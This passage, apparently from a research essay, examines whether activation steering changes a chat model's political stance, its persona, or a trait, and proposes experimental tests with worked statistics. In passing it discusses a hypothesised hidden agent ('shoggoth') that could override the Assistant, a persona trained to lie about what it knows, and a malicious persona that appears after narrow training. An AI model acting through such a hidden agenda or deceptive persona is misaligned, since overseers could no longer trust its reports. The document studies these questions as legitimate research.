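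The links also give Beckmann and Butlin a reason to reject Chalmers's threads. A new model can't use the old model's stored activations, so it has to compute its own from the transcript and may arrive at a different rhyme. They count this as a second mind.

Most steering studies compare a steered conversation with a separate unsteered one. On the virtual instance view, these are two different individuals, so the studies don't observe anyone changing their mind. To change one individual's politics, researchers would have to start steering partway through a conversation. The same individual would persist whether it kept its manner and opposed Medicare for All or began to write as a newspaper columnist. The view therefore identifies who holds the opinion without determining which of the three readings is right.

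The instance-persona view divides conversations more finely, defining a mind as the part of a virtual instance during which the model stays in one region of the persona space that Lu and colleagues mapped. For example, a long conversation about a model's inner life can move it from the usual Assistant to a character that claims to be conscious, which Beckmann and Butlin, following Chalmers, call Aura. On this view, Aura is a new individual. This makes each mind more coherent, because the Assistant and Aura each have fairly stable values while the whole conversation does not. The drawback is that Aura starts with access to everything the Assistant stored.

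Beckmann and Butlin tested how such a persona lasts from one reply to the next. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had become Aura and, without changing the text, altered the stored activations for its earlier replies by about 15% along the Assistant Axis. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model's answer was always a "ghost in the machine", and the edited model's was always a language model. The experiment is preliminary, but it suggests that if political steering selects a new persona, that persona might remain for a while after the steering stops.

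On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a particular persona, in whatever conversation it appears. If a user loses an account and then brings back a persona called Aura on the same model, many people would say it is the same Aura, and on this view they are right. The view also fits the wording of political studies, because it allows the same Assistant to answer in both the steered and the unsteered conversations.

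Its weakness is that the conversations share no memories. The same Assistant could oppose Medicare for All in a steered conversation and support it in another at the same moment. Beckmann and Butlin compare such contradictions to those of a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. The comparison is less convincing for steering, because the two conversations may contain exactly the same words.

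The model-persona view requires persona space to have regions with natural boundaries. Beckmann and Butlin see partial evidence for three: the Assistant, Aura, and a malicious persona that appears after several kinds of narrow training. None of these personas is partisan. If the regions are real, a model could move somewhat to the political right and still be the Assistant, just as a person's mood can change while they remain the same person. But the map of persona space comes from a single study of three open models, and if personas blend gradually into one another, any boundary would be partly arbitrary.

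Beckmann and Butlin also distinguish personas from roles, which are shallower. An Assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model that has taken on Voldemort as its persona does not. Similarly, when a steered model writes as a conservative congressman, the Assistant may be playing a role or may have been replaced by a new persona. Both count as a change of speaker, but only replacement should affect how the model behaves in situations the role doesn't cover.

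### Is there anything behind the Assistant?

The sceptic assumed that all of a model's views belong to its characters, but Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of agency in a chat model. Agency here means having preferences about the future and acting to fulfil them.

One view is that the network is an alien creature, called a shoggoth, that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own reasons and could override it. In that case, even a complete account of the Assistant's politics could fail to predict what the system does. The opposing view is that the network is like an operating system or simulation engine. It runs the Assistant but has no goals, much as the laws of physics have no goals for the people who live under them. There would then be no holder of political views to look for beyond the Assistant.

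An intermediate view is that a simple "router" chooses which persona to simulate. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know. Its answers about the Olympics might be the same in both cases.

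A hostile answer about Medicare for All is ambiguous in the same way, so it can't identify the speaker on its own. Answers to other questions often can. For example, Bob would know nothing about the 2022 World Cup, while Alice would know about it even if she were lying.

The evidence on the two pictures is mixed. When Claude was given a request for a cat poem without the chat format, it continued the text as a computer file. No hidden agent appeared, which counts against a strong shoggoth. However, when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a document with instructions for making anthrax, also outside the chat format, it always changed the subject. A pure predictor of documents would sometimes continue. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or this may be another case of persona leakage.

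Marks and colleagues expect personas to explain a lot of a model's behavior because reusing them is an easy way for the model to learn what post-training rewards. Developers mostly reward replies that a helpful, knowledgeable person could have written, and the model can already simulate such people. Marks and colleagues think personas may explain less as post-training grows or moves into tasks unlike anything a human does.

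In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026), Bostock replies that persona theory is already incomplete. A model that reasons before it answers may produce several candidate answers, compare them and pick one. This takes machinery for avoiding repetition and judging results, which has nothing to do with character, although a persona can influence which candidates appear and which one is chosen. Bostock's main worry is that further training will move a future superintelligence away from human values, but the point about reasoning is more useful for political steering. Steering might change a model's conclusion by making arguments about cost come up more often, while the same Assistant weighs them in the same way.

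Another reply, *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, objects to treating the Assistant as one character among many. It discusses a dispute over Chalmers's view that Claude "realizes" the Assistant instead of playing it. Jack Lindsey, a co-author of *The Persona Selection Model*, points out that a model can also answer as John F. Kennedy, and doubts that it realizes Kennedy. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* answers that a model which takes itself to be Kennedy will soon encounter evidence against this, such as its command of every common programming language, while a model that takes itself to be an AI assistant encounters the users and code interpreters it expects.

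If that is right, it gives us a way to tell the stance and speaker readings apart. An Assistant can run code and answer users while opposing Medicare for All, so a conservative Assistant is as workable a self-image as a liberal one. A columnist with thirty years at a newspaper is a less workable self-image, and we should expect it to fit badly in a long session of practical work, though nothing in a short prompt like Tam's contradicts it.

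*Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) questions whether "simulation" is the right word and argues that the Assistant is a fictional character the model generates. Dung and Thormann (2026) add that researchers use "roleplay" in several senses that may contradict one another. Neither point removes the distinction between changing an opinion and changing a character, because readers often draw it in fiction, as when they regard Scrooge as the same character after he changes his mind about charity.

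### Changing your mind and changing parts

A person can change an opinion without becoming a different character. A woman who has supported higher taxes for years may come to oppose them, yet still remember her childhood, tell the same jokes and want stricter gun laws. When an actor moves from one play to another, the new character has a different past, way of talking and set of views. The actor's own memories survive, but in this comparison the actor corresponds to the network and the character to the persona.

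The trait reading also has a human counterpart. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, a railway worker who became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his brain. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but he kept his memories, and we normally think of him as the same person before and after the accident. If Gage had started to insult politicians he once tolerated, we would try to explain it by his changed temper before considering a change in his political philosophy.

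Steering differs from ordinary persuasion because it supplies no reasons. A persuaded person can say which argument convinced her, but a steered model that explains its change of mind may be inventing the explanation. The model may also remember the conversation even if its persona has changed, because a new persona can draw on everything the old one stored. A made-up childhood is therefore better evidence of whether the persona has changed.

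The readings therefore make different predictions about everything except the steered opinion. An unchanged manner supports the stance reading only if the opinion on taxes moved. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) uses a pair of choices to show why both must be checked. A persona description gives someone's attitude to risk, and the model then chooses a sales region, where risk matters, and a phone case, where only colour matters. A model that ignored the description would choose the same colour every time, so a stable colour is informative only if the choice of region changes.

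The steering direction determines which other answers help distinguish a changed stance from a different persona. If researchers steered only on taxes, changed views on guns suggest a different persona. A general ideology direction should change views on both topics in either case, so non-political answers, such as the model's description of itself, are then better evidence.

Suppose the Assistant and a columnist differ on ten such questions, and each gives its typical answer 90% of the time, with every answer independent of the others. If the steered model gives the Assistant's answer to eight questions and the columnist's to two, that result is 9⁶, or about 531,000, times as likely from the Assistant as from the columnist. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether instances or personas are the real minds.

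### Where the line stays vague

Either speaker would have only a 0.15% chance of splitting evenly on those ten questions, so an even split would suggest a hybrid, perhaps an Assistant that calls itself an AI but has a columnist's vocabulary and grudges. Marks and colleagues list "What, precisely, is a persona?" among their open questions, along with how much knowledge and how many tendencies personas share. Without an answer to the first question, two researchers could agree on everything the hybrid would write and still disagree about whether it was the Assistant.

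A person's change of opinion can also spread to the rest of their life, as when a political conversion brings new friends, new reading and a new way of talking. With people, the order of events helps us tell a changed opinion from a changed character, because we can often see the opinion change first and the habits follow over several years. A steering vector changes everything at once, so we can't use the order of events to separate the two.

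The distinction is especially hard to draw in politics, because the Assistant's usual reticence may be part of its character. A judge who begins to campaign for a party may have held the same opinions for decades, but has stopped behaving as a judge. Similarly, an Assistant that calls Medicare for All a nightmare has dropped its reticence as well as expressed a view. If it already favoured one side when pressed, we could compare its positions before and after steering. If it had no position, steering gave it one, and whether that counts as a changed stance depends on how much the lack of a position was part of its character.

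## Tests that could tell the readings apart

A steered model's answers to other questions can show whether it has a new opinion or a new character, though some mixed cases are hard to classify. Six tests could elicit those answers. Each starts with the same chat model in its normal chat template, the same ideology direction, and a steering strength that clearly shifts the model's politics without making its text incoherent. No one appears to have run all six on an ideology direction, and researchers have tried several of them only on other directions, such as preferences between tasks.

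| Test | If the stance changed | If the speaker changed | If a trait changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask who is speaking | Still an AI assistant, near its usual place on the Assistant Axis | A human or another invented character | Usually still an AI, but possibly further from the Assistant |
| Fix the speaker, then steer | Most of the political shift remains | Most of it disappears | Every character's tone changes, with varying political effects |
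| Ask what each party believes | Accurate answers alongside changed advocacy | Mostly accurate answers, perhaps with a caricature of opponents | The same content in a different tone |
| Compare the pattern of shifts | Policy answers follow partisan gaps in surveys, while tastes barely move | Policies and tastes both move as under a persona prompt | The largest shifts occur where tone or mood affects the answer most |
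| Remove the Assistant and trait components | Most of the shift remains | Some is lost if the new speaker is far from the Assistant | Most of it disappears |
| Stop steering but keep the text | The old views return on new subjects | The character continues onto new subjects | The usual manner mostly returns |

### Ask who is speaking

After a steered model gives a political opinion, researchers can leave the steering on and ask the model who it is, what it is called and where it came from. Lu and colleagues asked similar questions when they steered models away from the Assistant, though they also gave the models roles to play. A judge model labelled each answer as coming from the Assistant, a human, a nonhuman character with an invented name such as "AccountBot", or a mystical figure. An answer counted as human if it gave a human name or mentioned lived experience. A political version of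 the test should leave out the roles, so that any new identity comes from the steering.

Researchers can measure where the same answers fall on the Assistant Axis. Steering shifts this position automatically whenever the ideology direction overlaps with the axis, so they should take the measurement while the unsteered model reads the finished text. They should also compare answers to the same question, because the content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in position in Lu and colleagues' conversations.

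The main confound is that asking a model its name may return it to the Assistant persona, even if it wrote an essay as a columnist, because post-training gives models a lot of practice at identifying themselves as AI systems. Indirect questions, such as how it came to hold its view, would help, because a model answering as a columnist might describe a first job or a conversation with a neighbour.

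Identity answers do respond to changes of role, though. Lampinen and colleagues asked Gemma questions like "Are you a large language model?" before and after the conversation in which it appears to call itself a god. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 63%, a much larger drop than on general facts. The identity test needs a measure like this, which changes with the role while general knowledge stays largely intact.

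A steered model can also correct itself partway through an answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that did this, and it never happened in 7,892 trials with the steering off. Raters should therefore judge the beginning and end of an answer separately. Otherwise, they may record the identity of an Assistant that has already recovered from the steering.

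Researchers could also ask the steered model to guess the user's politics. If its answers still identify it as an AI but now label the user a conservative, the steering may have changed how the model represents the user.

### Fix the speaker, then steer

Gilg and colleagues steered task choices under six persona prompts, and their experiment is the best model for this test. A political version would prompt the model with characters whose politics aren't mentioned, such as a retired pharmacist or a chess coach, then steer each of them on the same policy questions. If the pharmacist moves as far right as the Assistant did and is still recognisably the same pharmacist, a change of persona can't explain the shift.

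To avoid testing six versions of one personality, Gilg and colleagues measured the task preferences of 15 candidate characters, grouped similar ones together and picked from different groups. They also checked whether the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" changes the default speaker, and found that the model's utilities for 200 tasks had a correlation of 0.975 with its utilities without any prompt. An explicit Assistant prompt is therefore a sensible seventh condition, because it fixes the speaker without introducing a new one.

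A persona prompt might block steering for reasons unrelated to the speaker. Earlier experiments found that a character description can cancel a personality vector, and the log-odds calculation shows how a prompt can make a change of speaker very unlikely. If the shift disappears under the pharmacist prompt but survives under the Assistant prompt, we should suspect that the pharmacist prompt counteracted the vector.

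Steering can also intensify whichever character is present. When a model was prompted to play the cruel Damien Kross, steering with Gilg and colleagues' preference direction raised a blind judge's rating of evilness from 3.14 to 4.9, while the default Assistant stayed at the bottom of the scale. If an ideology direction worked like this, steering to the right would make a left-wing character more left-wing. Steering a few characters with stated politics on each side would show whether this happens.

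A stricter version would steer only the words that name a policy. Gilg and colleagues tried something similar with long business requests, some containing an ethical problem and others a harmless detail in its place. Negative steering on the harmless detail made the model raise a nonexistent ethical concern 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered a neutral stretch of similar length. If a political shift likewise depended on steering the words "Medicare for All" and not a nearby sentence about formatting, a general switch to another persona would not explain it well. However, adding a conservative direction to those words might make the model treat the proposal as a Republican one, so researchers should also ask the model which party supports it.

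### Ask what each party believes

Researchers can ask the steered model for its own opinion on each issue and for what most Democrats and most Republicans believe about it, then compare its descriptions of the parties with surveys. A person who changes their mind about gun control still knows what the other side thinks. Similarly, if the model's opinions move and its descriptions of the parties stay accurate, steering has changed what the model advocates without damaging its knowledge of what each party believes.

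That result would fit the stance reading, but it would not rule out a new persona, because a conservative columnist also knows what Democrats want. The model's errors would be more informative. A partisan persona might say that Democrats want to confiscate every gun, while an Assistant with conservative opinions should describe Democrats much as it did before steering. If steering instead makes the model attribute conservative policies to both parties, it is probably just adding conservative content, regardless of whose views the model is describing.

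Tam's tweets would allow a precise version. Researchers could have the steered model guess each author's party and use signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two categories apart from a preference for one label. The ability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of Republican tweets that the model labels Republican, F is the share of Democratic tweets that it labels Republican, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve.

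For example, suppose H is 64% and F is 36% without steering, so that d′ is 0.72. After steering, H rises to 84% and F to 62%. Accuracy falls from 64% to 61%, which could look like a loss of knowledge, but d′ is still 0.69. The model can tell the parties apart almost as well as before and has mainly become readier to answer "Republican". (These figures are invented.)

That readiness is the main confound, since steering could have made the word "Republican" more likely in general. Having the model answer "Party A" or "Party B", and swapping which party each label stands for between trials, would reduce this problem. A few questions without political content, such as which of two words comes first alphabetically, would show whether the vector disturbs factual answers in general.

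The closest existing experiment is Zhang's, in which steered models still chose Biden when asked to vote as a liberal. Harder questions about the parties might reveal damage that the voting question did not.

### Compare the pattern of shifts

Two vectors can produce the same average shift but change the answers to different questions. To compare them, researchers need a set of policy questions and a set about tastes, such as pets, music, holidays and restaurants. For each question i, they would record the shift caused by steering (s_i), the gap between conservatives and liberals in a survey (g_i), and the shift caused by a conservative persona prompt (p_i).

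If steering changes a general political stance, s_i should follow g_i on policy and stay near zero on tastes, because people who change their minds about taxes don't usually change their taste in music. If steering selects a conservative character, s_i should follow p_i on both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the persona prompt moves policy answers by an average of 0.60 and taste answers by 0.24. A steering vector that also moves policy answers by 0.60 should move taste answers by about 0.24 if it selects the same character, and by very little if it changes only the stance.

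This test only works if the persona prompt is about as extreme as the steering. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) offers a suitable set of 12 ideological personas, ranging in intensity from hedged language to total commitment. It also includes a neutral prompt of matching length, to check whether length alone changes the answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tests a model without a persona and with five ideological ones, and varies whether the prompt gives a short label or a detailed description. Researchers could use sets like these to find the prompt whose average policy shift matches the steering vector's, then compare the other answers.

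A prompt naming a real politician would be a less fair comparison. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering did at least as well as prompting for personality traits but much worse for imitating public figures, which requires specific knowledge. Steered text also scored 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted text. A steered model that fails to resemble a particular senator may still be simulating an ordinary conservative.

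The main confound is that politics and tastes are correlated in the models' training text. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam describes a feature that responded most strongly to tweets about social justice, abortion and guns, and 28 of the top 30 tweets came from Democrats. In the base model, this feature was also active for prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. Steering along a direction that contains such features could therefore change consumer advice directly, without selecting a different persona.

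The nearest existing result comes from Tam's non-political prompts. Besides the recommendations of cities and cars, Tam tested advice on cooking a steak while steering along individual features and the full partisan direction. The advice was much the same in every condition, for both the base and the post-trained model. One question can't establish a pattern, especially since liberals and conservatives may not cook steak differently. The test needs dozens of questions on which surveys have already found that the two groups differ.

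### Remove the Assistant and trait components

If the political effect comes from hostility, agreeableness or distance from the Assistant, it should disappear when researchers take those components out of the ideology direction. With a single unwanted direction, they can subtract the part of v that lies along it. Several directions usually overlap with each other, and subtracting them one at a time would remove the shared parts twice. To avoid this, researchers place the directions in the columns of a matrix A and compute

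v_rest = v − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

The resulting vector, v_rest, is orthogonal to every column of A. Researchers then rescale it to the original length, |v|, and steer again.

Restoring the length addresses the objection that the new vector is weaker only because it is shorter, but it also amplifies what remains. In the earlier example of ten overlapping persona directions, researchers would have to multiply the remainder by about 3.2, which could give even a minor political component a strong effect. Researchers should therefore report results with and without the restored length, and also steer with the removed part alone. If that part produces most of the shift, that would directly support the trait reading.

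Taking out ordinary random directions is a poor control, because they barely overlap with v and removing them changes almost nothing. A better control has the same overlap without the meaning. If v has length one and a cosine of c with the Assistant Axis, researchers can construct

u = cv + √(1 − c²) r

where r is a random direction of length one at right angles to v. Removing u leaves a vector of the same length, and with the same cosine to v, as removing the Assistant Axis does. If removing the axis reduces the political effect much more than removing u, the loss is due to what the axis encodes.

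The main confound is that traits can return after the steering layer, as the side effects Adarsh and colleagues measured suggest. A political shift that remains after removal may therefore still depend on tone. Raters should check whether the tone returned to normal, and researchers could add a corrective vector if it did not. In one version of their method, Adarsh and colleagues removed the part of the corrective vector that lay along the steering vector, so the correction would interfere less with the intended effect.

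Tam's feature experiments in *The Neutral Mask* come closest to this test. A feature that Tam classifies as a style of writing about energy, taxes and spending moved the partisan score by 1.29, nearly as much as a feature for attacks on President Biden at the same strength. Style therefore overlaps with the partisan direction almost as much as this policy content does. But steering along single features left the post-trained model's text balanced, so the experiments don't show which part of the full direction changes that model's answers.

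One of Tam's style features also suggests an overlap with the Assistant. It activates on formal posts with numbered points, statistics and sources, and 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam counted were from Republicans. It contributed more than any other feature to the post-trained model's partisan score on 83 of 84 prompts, with steak again the exception. Tam concludes that the score partly reflects the format that post-training encourages. If so, steering to the right along this direction may move the model slightly toward the Assistant's formal style, and removing the Assistant Axis is an obvious next experiment.

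### Stop steering

In the final test, researchers steer the model for a few replies, then turn the steering off and ask new questions. The test needs several versions because the effect could persist through the text of the earlier replies or through the activations the model stored while writing them.

| Version | Earlier text | Stored activations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary continuation | Kept | Kept from the steered replies |
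| Rereading | Kept | Recomputed without steering |
| Fresh start | Deleted | Deleted |

The fresh start is a check on the experiment, because under all three readings the model should return to normal when no trace of the steering remains. The other versions can distinguish the readings. If the steered text came from a conservative columnist, an unsteered model that reads it should tend to continue as the columnist, with the same biography and similar opinions on new subjects. If the text came from an Assistant with an altered stance, the unsteered Assistant may defend or retract its earlier answer, but it should give its usual opinion on a new issue.

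Comparing the ordinary continuation with rereading isolates the effect of the stored activations. The evidence on their importance is mixed. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer and found that the altered activations stored there had little effect on most later tokens. But when Beckmann and Butlin edited the stored activations for a model's earlier replies, its answer to "who are you?" changed every time. The results may differ because the edits in *VERS* affected only a small number of positions.

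*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) ran a similar test within a single pass through the layers, adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. In all 14 cases, from two models, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, so the added vector did not quickly turn into a lasting internal change. The tasks concerned words, not politics, but the finding suggests that any persistence after steering stops will come mostly from the text.

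The main confound is imitation, since a model may keep writing conservative replies because the conversation already contains some. To measure this, researchers could ask the unsteered Assistant to write the strongest conservative case, then insert that essay as if it were an earlier reply. If later answers shift as far as they do after a steered essay, steering has added no effect beyond that of the essay's text.

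The closest result comes from Lampinen and colleagues, who found that Gemma's internal scores changed in much the same way whether it wrote the replies itself or was given a prewritten conversation. This supports using the rereading version in place of a live conversation. When they added a final exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier claims, the scores moved partway back toward normal. A political version should therefore wait until the end to ask the model to evaluate its previous answers, because the question could itself restore the Assistant persona.

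### A general shift toward agreement

A steered model might look more conservative because it has become more willing to agree. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a direction that could cause this. They had Qwen 2.5 14B support or oppose 175 statements on subjects such as abortion, and applied principal component analysis to its activations on a roughly balanced subset. At layer 28, the position along the first component correlated at 0.892 with the model's decision.

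Steering along the component also changed whether the model rated news headlines as positive or negative, so the component was not specific to values. When the model judged statements about the order of letters in the alphabet, positions on this component correlated at 0.995 with positions on a separate true-false axis. Lu, Song and Wang conclude that approval and belief share a common direction, and they found similar effects in eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

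Asking for reasons does not solve the problem, because a well-argued reply to a conservative proposition could still come from a general push toward agreement. When asked a question about toads and frogs, the model stressed their differences if pushed toward "no" and their taxonomic relationship if pushed toward "yes". It also argued for or against controversial claims depending on which way it was pushed.

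Reverse-worded items can separate the two effects. For every statement that a conservative would accept, such as "Taxes on the rich are too high", the questionnaire needs one that a liberal would accept, such as "Taxes on the rich are too low". Let s be the conservative shift and g the general shift toward agreement. If the effects add up, agreement rises by g + s on conservative statements and by g − s on liberal ones. Therefore

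s = (C − L)/2 and g = (C + L)/2

where C and L are the average increases in agreement with conservative and liberal statements.

Suppose, for example, that agreement rises by 0.70 on conservative statements and 0.10 on liberal ones. The political shift is half the difference, 0.30, and the agreement shift is the average, 0.40. On a questionnaire where 80% of the statements are conservative, the apparent political shift would be 0.30 + 0.40 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.54, nearly twice the real one.

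Changing "Do you agree?" to "Do you disagree?" is a poor substitute for reversing the statement, because a model can favor "no" under both wordings. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on differently worded questions about legal texts. On 3,394 English items, Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" 1,391 times to plain yes-or-no questions and 1,390 times when asked whether it disagreed, although "no" then had the opposite meaning. It chose the equivalent of "no" only 479 times when the question named both options. Braun found a similar preference for "no" in English for most of the models, but no clear pattern in German or Polish. Researchers should therefore have the model choose between two opposing statements, and vary their order and labels.

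### Random directions, strengths and ratings

Every test should also use random directions with the same length as the ideology direction. One is not enough, because its effect could be unusually small or large. With 19, an ideology direction no different from them would have only a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest conservative shift. A stricter control would be to shuffle the party labels in the training data and fit new directions, which would reflect the same tweets and subjects without consistently separating the parties. The mood directions discussed earlier are still necessary, since even a shuffled direction may not represent a recognisable emotion.

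Tests should steer in both directions and at several strengths. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) shows why multiple-choice results are not enough. In open-ended text, steering for sycophancy worked as intended, with average scores of 1.35, 2.29 and 2.77 under negative, zero and positive steering. But steering for hallucination raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08 in either direction. Researchers who tested only the positive direction might have concluded that the vector controlled hallucination. A political vector could likewise make text more extreme whichever way it is applied, so each test should use essays as well as forced choices.

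The range of steering strengths should be fixed using questions that are not part of the test. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the strongest setting they display after looking at the main results, partly based on a coherence check. This is reasonable for exploration, but in a comparison of three explanations it would let researchers stop at the strength that favours one of them.

Raters should not know the steering strength, the direction or the question being tested. Different raters should judge politics and identity, because a reader who sees a columnist's byline may rate the argument as more conservative. Researchers could also remove names and biographies from the text before the political rating. Model judges can do much of the rating if people check a sample, as Adarsh and colleagues did. A general measure of fluency can't replace these ratings. In Adarsh and colleagues'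 study, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, correlated at most 0.38 with any of the 15 style features.

### Two models with the same shift

Suppose two models each move 0.60 to the right on a scale from −1 to 1. The figures in this example are invented.

| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original political shift | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shift after removing the Assistant and trait components | 0.55 | 0.15 |
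| Shift with a fixed speaker | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Answers that still identify as an AI | 96% | 35% |

Model A fits the stance reading. About 92% of its shift remains when components are removed, and 83% remains when the speaker is fixed. The 4% of answers with another identity can't explain the result either. Even if they had all moved across the whole scale, a distance of 2, they would have contributed only 0.08 to the average shift, leaving 0.52 from answers that still identify as an AI. We should still check for a general shift toward agreement and for a change in the model's view of the user, since neither requires a new speaker.

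Model B's results mostly support the other two readings. Removing the components reduces its shift by 0.45, and fixing the speaker reduces it by 0.50. These reductions add up to 0.95, more than the original shift, so they can't be separate parts of it. If both interventions only remove parts of the effect, at least 0.35 of the shift depends on both. This could happen if moving away from the Assistant allowed the model to adopt a conservative character.

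Comparing the answers by stated identity would test that explanation. If the 35% that identify as an AI shifted by 0.10, the same as with a fixed speaker, the other 65% must have shifted by about 0.87 to produce the average of 0.60. That would be strong evidence for a change of speaker. If both groups shifted by 0.60, the new identity would not explain the new politics, and a trait that affects every speaker would be more plausible.

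The small differences shouldn't count for much. With 200 questions and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the shifts, each average has a standard error of about 0.035. The gap between 0.15 and 0.10 in Model B is only about one standard error, so we can't use it to tell whether the trait or the speaker matters more.

Other combinations would require a further experiment before anyone chose a reading:

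| After removal | With a fixed speaker | Identifies as an AI | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 96% | The same speaker has a changed trait | Remove a direction with matching overlap but no meaning |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 96% | The persona prompt blocks steering, or the Assistant is playing a role | Repeat with an explicit Assistant prompt |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 35% | The vector changes stance and identity separately | Compare the shifts of answers with and without an AI identity |
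| 0.30 | 0.30 | 70% | Several changes at once | Look at each issue separately |

In the last case, the averages might hide a clear difference between issues. The model's new view on taxes might persist under every intervention, while its new view on abortion appears only when it writes as someone else. Steering would then have changed the model's stance on taxes but selected a different persona on abortion, so neither "stance direction" nor "persona direction" would describe the whole vector.
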